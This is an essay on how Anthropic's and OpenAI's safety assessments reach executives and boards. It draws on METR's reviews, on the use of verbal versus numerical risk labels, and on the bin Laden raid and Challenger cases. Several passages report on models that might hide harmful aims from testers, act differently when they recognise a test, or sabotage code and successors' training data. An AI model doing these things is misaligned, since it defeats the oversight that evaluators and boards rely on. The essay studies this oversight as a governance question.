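At Anthropic, specialists assess the risks and draft the risk report, then ask colleagues to look for weak methods and missing evidence. The draft and the criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and what to do next. They then send the decision, the report and the criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that appoints some of its directors. The board and the trust have to approve a report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the danger that other companies' models pose anyway.

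At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group receives one report on a model's abilities and another on its safeguards. The group estimates the residual risk and advises the company's leaders on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The leaders can approve or reject that advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees major releases, according to an update for the Paris AI summit (OpenAI, 2025). In 2024 the company said that its leaders would brief this committee on safety evaluations and that the committee could delay a release.

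| Who receives the evidence | What arrives | Doubt that can be lost on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's specialists | Test scores and staff surveys | How unsure each person was, if the form offers only broad answers |
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The draft report and colleagues' criticism | Objections that nobody wrote down |
| Anthropic's board and trust | The decision, the report and the criticism | Little, but it usually arrives after the decision |
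| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Reports on abilities and safeguards | Results that the testers left out |
| OpenAI's leadership | The group's recommendation | Disagreement within the group |
| The OpenAI board's committee | A briefing from leadership | Anything leadership does not mention |

Anthropic sends the criticism up with the report, which is a safeguard because an objection that the drafters rejected can still reach the chief executive. The company also shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, who could notice if something important were missing. Until July 2026, it promised the full report to all staff with regular clearance. An employee who thinks the company has broken the policy can report this anonymously and doesn't have to tell the Responsible Scaling Officer.

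The boards of Anthropic and OpenAI are in a weaker position than the executives. Anthropic's directors normally learn of a decision after the executives have made it, and OpenAI's directors depend on a briefing from the people they are supposed to oversee. GovAI suggested that Anthropic could require board approval before deploying any model above a certain capability level, which would add little burden.

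### Sixteen answers and one sentence

In its first general risk report, published in February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Its main evidence was the survey of 16 staff, which it summarised in one sentence: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

METR obtained the questions and some details of the follow-up, and its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes what lay behind that sentence. The lowest available answer to the most important question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought there was a 40 per cent chance that the model could soon replace a junior researcher had to tick the same box as someone who thought the chance was one in a million. If all 16 people had put the chance at 30 per cent, the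 report could have contained the same sentence, even though a developer with a 5 per cent cut-off would have had to act.

Five of the 16 did not choose that answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The Opus 4.6 system card mentioned these five, but the risk report's sentence did not. METR saw only summaries of the conversations and had no reason to suspect strong pressure. But the follow-up could correct mistakes in only one direction, because nobody asked the other 11 whether they had misread the question or wanted to change their answers.

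One of the five never answered the question directly, even after the follow-up. METR objected that Anthropic had counted this as a no. The correct summary was that 15 people had put the chance below 50 per cent and one had not answered. By the zero-count calculation used earlier for this survey, up to 18 per cent of the staff could still think the model good enough if 15 people said no, compared with 17 per cent if 16 did. The miscount therefore had little effect on the strength of the evidence, far less than the broad answer category had.

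METR also thought the form might have nudged people towards lower answers. Respondents first read that the survey was a main input on ruling the next safety level in or out, and the heading above the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample, and either a "<1%" option or a blank space for any percentage. These changes would be easy to make, and the last would show readers the spread of opinion.

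METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because there were no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research after months of public use. Anthropic's executives may also have known more than they published, since METR found some of the private evidence reassuring. But a board member with only the report could not have known that the main survey was unable to distinguish a 1 per cent chance from a 49 per cent one.

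### What "very low" and "low" convey

Anthropic says its risk reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but their headline conclusions are in words, not numbers. The table lists the conclusions for alignment risk, the danger that a misaligned model contributes to a catastrophe.

| Date | Anthropic document | Label |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot report on Claude Opus 4 | "very low, but not completely negligible" |
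| February 2026 | Sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | "very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Risk update for Mythos Preview | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| June 2026 | System card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | "low" |
| July 2026 | System card for Opus 5 | "very low" for Fable 5, with no new concerns about Opus 5 |
| August 2026 | General risk report | "low" |

The April label is the most informative because it shows that the risk has risen even though the phrase has stayed the same. The Opus 5 card has a similar label, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 5* as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview". Without such notes, a risk could grow several times over within the "very low" category and nobody outside the company would know.

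The June and July labels are harder to reconcile. In June, Anthropic wrote that the alignment risk "remains" low, and in July it wrote that it had assessed the risk from Fable 5 as very low. The June label may have been for Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, or the writer may have used "low" loosely. If Anthropic had published a range for each label, readers could have told whether the estimate had changed.

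In August the company raised its assessment from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Readers can see from this that the risk rose, but not whether it doubled or went up a hundredfold. The missing numbers matter to anyone considering the combined risk from several developers. Suppose five developers each run the same risk for five years. If "very low" means 1 in 100 a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 22 per cent, assuming the risks are independent. If it means 1 in 10,000, the chance is about 0.25 per cent. Either annual risk would count as "very unlikely" on the climate panel's scale.

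A single label also has to cover both the size of the risk and how sure the company is about it. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) observes that the risk from automated research stayed at "low" in August "with noticeably less conviction", because the best task-based tests had stopped being informative. A reader who compared only the labels would have seen no change. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, complains that Anthropic concedes versions of his objections at several points in the August report but leaves its conclusions unchanged. The label may have been broad enough to still fit after those concessions. If the drafters had given an estimate before and after considering each objection, readers could have seen whether the objection had any effect.

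Readers also cannot tell from the label "very low" why the risk was judged to be low. In April, Anthropic argued that if Mythos Preview had consistently harmful aims, its assessment would probably have found them. Redwood Research examined the assessment's reliability and suggested that it was not yet critical, because models of this level seemed unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. Both arguments support the label, but a more capable model would directly weaken the second, and the label would then depend on whether the tests would have caught harmful aims.

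Some uncertainty never reaches decision-makers because nobody has noticed the problem that should cause it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one example from the August report. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on traffic from the platforms it uses to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access and produced roughly 133 million exchanges. The company had not noticed the gap when it wrote its February report, and in August it had to revise its earlier verdict on these weapons. An allowance for unknown faults in the safeguards would have helped in February, but more careful wording would not have.

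### What METR disputed in the sabotage report

METR's other major review covered Anthropic's February report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. Anthropic defines sabotage as autonomous actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The company considered eight ways this could happen, such as a model hiding flaws in code or poisoning the training data of its successors. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It fully agreed on five of the eight routes and mostly agreed on the other three.

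METR agreed less with parts of the supporting argument. One of Anthropic's four main claims was that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding harmful aims from its testers. METR marked its view of that claim as "uncertain". It thought Anthropic had not examined deeply enough whether the model behaved differently when it recognised a test. It also found little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. The main evidence for that limit was again a small staff survey, which METR did not think would reliably catch new dangerous abilities.

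Testers observed some clearly misaligned actions, and Anthropic concluded that they did not indicate dangerous aims. METR pointed out that Anthropic never said, even roughly, how much misaligned behaviour, or what kind, would be incompatible with that conclusion. The judgement may well have been right, but without a standard set beforehand, a chief executive can't tell whether the testers would have reached the same conclusion after twice as many incidents.

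Anthropic gave METR some of the relevant details only in private. It said that an automated check for harmful incentives had failed on 4 per cent of the training environments, which staff then reviewed by hand, and that one set of sabotage experiments had methodological problems. Those problems meant that Opus 4.6 was probably less skilled at covert sabotage than reported, which slightly reassured METR, but they also made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the other experiments.

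METR was more confident in its conclusion because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The executives who approved the release did not have that evidence. Those weeks are also better evidence about some dangers than others. Thousands of users would probably have noticed if the model could do a researcher's whole job, but a few weeks without an incident are weak evidence about rare events. A model that would cause a visible incident once a year on average still has about a 91 per cent chance of causing none in its first five weeks.

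Outside review is more useful to decision makers if it comes before the decision. In Anthropic's formal procedure, reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. The company hopes eventually to have reviews finished before the board and trust look at a report. The first review of the research section took longer. METR began it on 6 March and published it on 8 May. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not use it. METR was free to tell the public that a review was under way, so a veto would have been noticeable. METR wants to limit this right to redactions in future. It has also tried writing the assessment itself. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Under this approach, company staff do not draft the assessment, but the companies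 still control what METR can see.

### The bin Laden raid

In the spring of 2011, President Obama faced an unusually open disagreement over how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound the CIA had found in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Nobody had identified him there, and the estimates ran from 30 or 40 per cent up to 95 per cent. Obama found this confusing and told his advisers that it was a coin flip. He said afterwards that such probabilities had disguised the uncertainty instead of giving him useful information. Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser examine the episode in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2015).

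Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that he could have combined the estimates into one probability without losing anything that mattered for the choice. The cost formula shows why. Let adviser *i* give a probability *pᵢ*, and let *wᵢ* be the weight the president puts on that adviser, with all the weights adding up to 1. If a needless raid would lose *F*, the expected loss from acting is

$$\sum_i w_i(1-p_i)F = (1-\bar{p})F,$$

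where *p̄* is the weighted average. The same is true of the loss from not acting, so only the average affects which choice is better. Four equally credible advisers at 40, 60, 80 and 95 per cent give an average of about 69 per cent. Treating that as a coin flip would lead to the wrong decision whenever the cut-off was between 50 and 69 per cent.

Weighting the advisers' estimates equally is only a starting point, because they had seen much the same evidence. Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director, put the probability at 60 per cent and attributed the differences between estimates partly to experience. Counterterrorism officers had had a run of successes, while people like him remembered being wrong about Iraq's weapons.

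The spread around an estimate matters more when a board can wait before deciding. Friedman and Zeckhauser propose that a statement of confidence should convey how far new information might move an estimate. If testers put the chance that a model has crossed a threshold at 30 per cent, and another week of tests could move that to 5 or 60 per cent, the tests may be well worth the wait. If no available test would move the estimate much, the board should decide now.

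Obama ordered the raid, and bin Laden was there. Things with a 40 per cent chance happen often, so the outcome doesn't show that the adviser who said 95 per cent had judged the evidence best. The advisers did at least give Obama their numbers, so he knew how far apart their estimates were. On Sherman Kent's board, the agreed wording had hidden a similar spread.

### The Challenger launch

On 27 January 1986, the evening before the space shuttle Challenger was due to launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature of any earlier flight. The forecast was far colder, and they feared that cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the rockets' joints. After NASA officials challenged the recommendation, Thiokol's managers asked for a break to confer and then reversed it over their engineers'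 objections. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven crew members died.

Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the contractor Morton Thiokol, told the presidential commission on the Challenger accident that he and his colleagues had been expected to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that the launch was unsafe. Normally a contractor had to show that its equipment was ready to fly. The burden of proof shifted during a single conference call, without any change to NASA's rules, because the people on the call treated the launch as the default. A rule-out standard in an AI company's policy could fail the same way if executives ask the safety team to prove that a model is dangerous.

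The engineers did have evidence, but they presented it badly. Their case concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings, and these had occurred in both warm and cold weather. The commission added the undamaged flights. All four flights at 63°F or below had O-ring damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four cold ones was

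$$\frac{\binom{20}{3}}{\binom{24}{7}} \approx 0.003.$$

In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley fitted a statistical model to the data available before the launch and estimated at least a 13 per cent chance of catastrophic joint failure at 31°F, compared with about 2 per cent at 60°F. The 13 per cent figure is rough, because they knew how the flight had ended when they chose what to analyse, and 31°F was far colder than any earlier launch. A risk of that size is nowhere near proof that a launch will fail, so a standard requiring such proof would have allowed the launch. But waiting for a warm day would have cut the risk by about 11 percentage points, which is worthwhile if losing the shuttle and its crew is more than about nine times as bad as the delay.

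The commission also found that the senior NASA officials who gave the final approval did not know that Thiokol had first recommended against launching or that its engineers still objected. They received a signed recommendation to launch. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, found a similar gap in estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any given flight. Working engineers put it at about 1 in 100, and managers at about 1 in 100,000.

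The two cases show very different ways to pass on a disputed judgement. They cannot show how often open disagreement leads to better decisions, because writers retell them for how they ended. OpenAI's reporting chain would resemble the Challenger one if its leaders received only the advisory group's recommendation, without the votes or the dissents. In its September 2026 guidelines for training runs, OpenAI asks staff to record dissents, which should make that less likely.

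### Whether numbers change decisions

In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Friedman, Zeckhauser and the psychologist Jennifer Lerner tested how stating probabilities as numbers affects decision makers. In their experiments, several hundred national security professionals read about hypothetical operations with uncertain prospects, such as a drone strike, with the chances given in either words or numbers. Those given numbers were less willing to support the risky action and more interested in gathering further information. Critics of numbers had worried that false precision would make people too ready to act.

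A board considering a release may react similarly, since releasing the model is the risky action and more tests are usually possible. But the experiment measured what people preferred, and a more cautious choice is not always better. If a board's cut-off is already too low, seeing numbers might lead it to hold back models it should release.

The same research found, however, that using numbers made participants more overconfident when they had to estimate probabilities themselves, and that the least accurate estimators were affected most. A tester who writes "2 per cent" when the evidence supports 10 per cent can get a dangerous model past a 5 per cent cut-off. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser thought training might correct this. Companies could also score their testers' past forecasts, which is hardly possible if testers write "very low" instead of a number.

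Converting good numerical estimates into words also discards information. Friedman, Zeckhauser and three colleagues took 888,328 forecasts of world events from a forecasting tournament and rounded them to the categories that common probability phrases imply (*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, 2018). The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate than the originals. Most of the questions were resolved within months, so forecasters could learn from their mistakes, which safety teams often can't do.

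Executives may also fear that admitting to a range will make a report less credible. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether stating uncertainty lowers the public's trust. Their five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, involved 5,780 people. Some participants saw only a figure on a subject such as unemployment, migration or global warming, while others also saw a numerical range or a verbal warning that the figure might be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words.

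For a company that already has a range, this is a reason to print it rather than add a phrase like "though this assessment is uncertain". But the ranges in the experiments were fairly narrow, and readers had no decision to make. A board told that the chance of a catastrophe is between 0.1 and 5 per cent might well lose confidence, and would have good reason to if the cut-off is inside that range.
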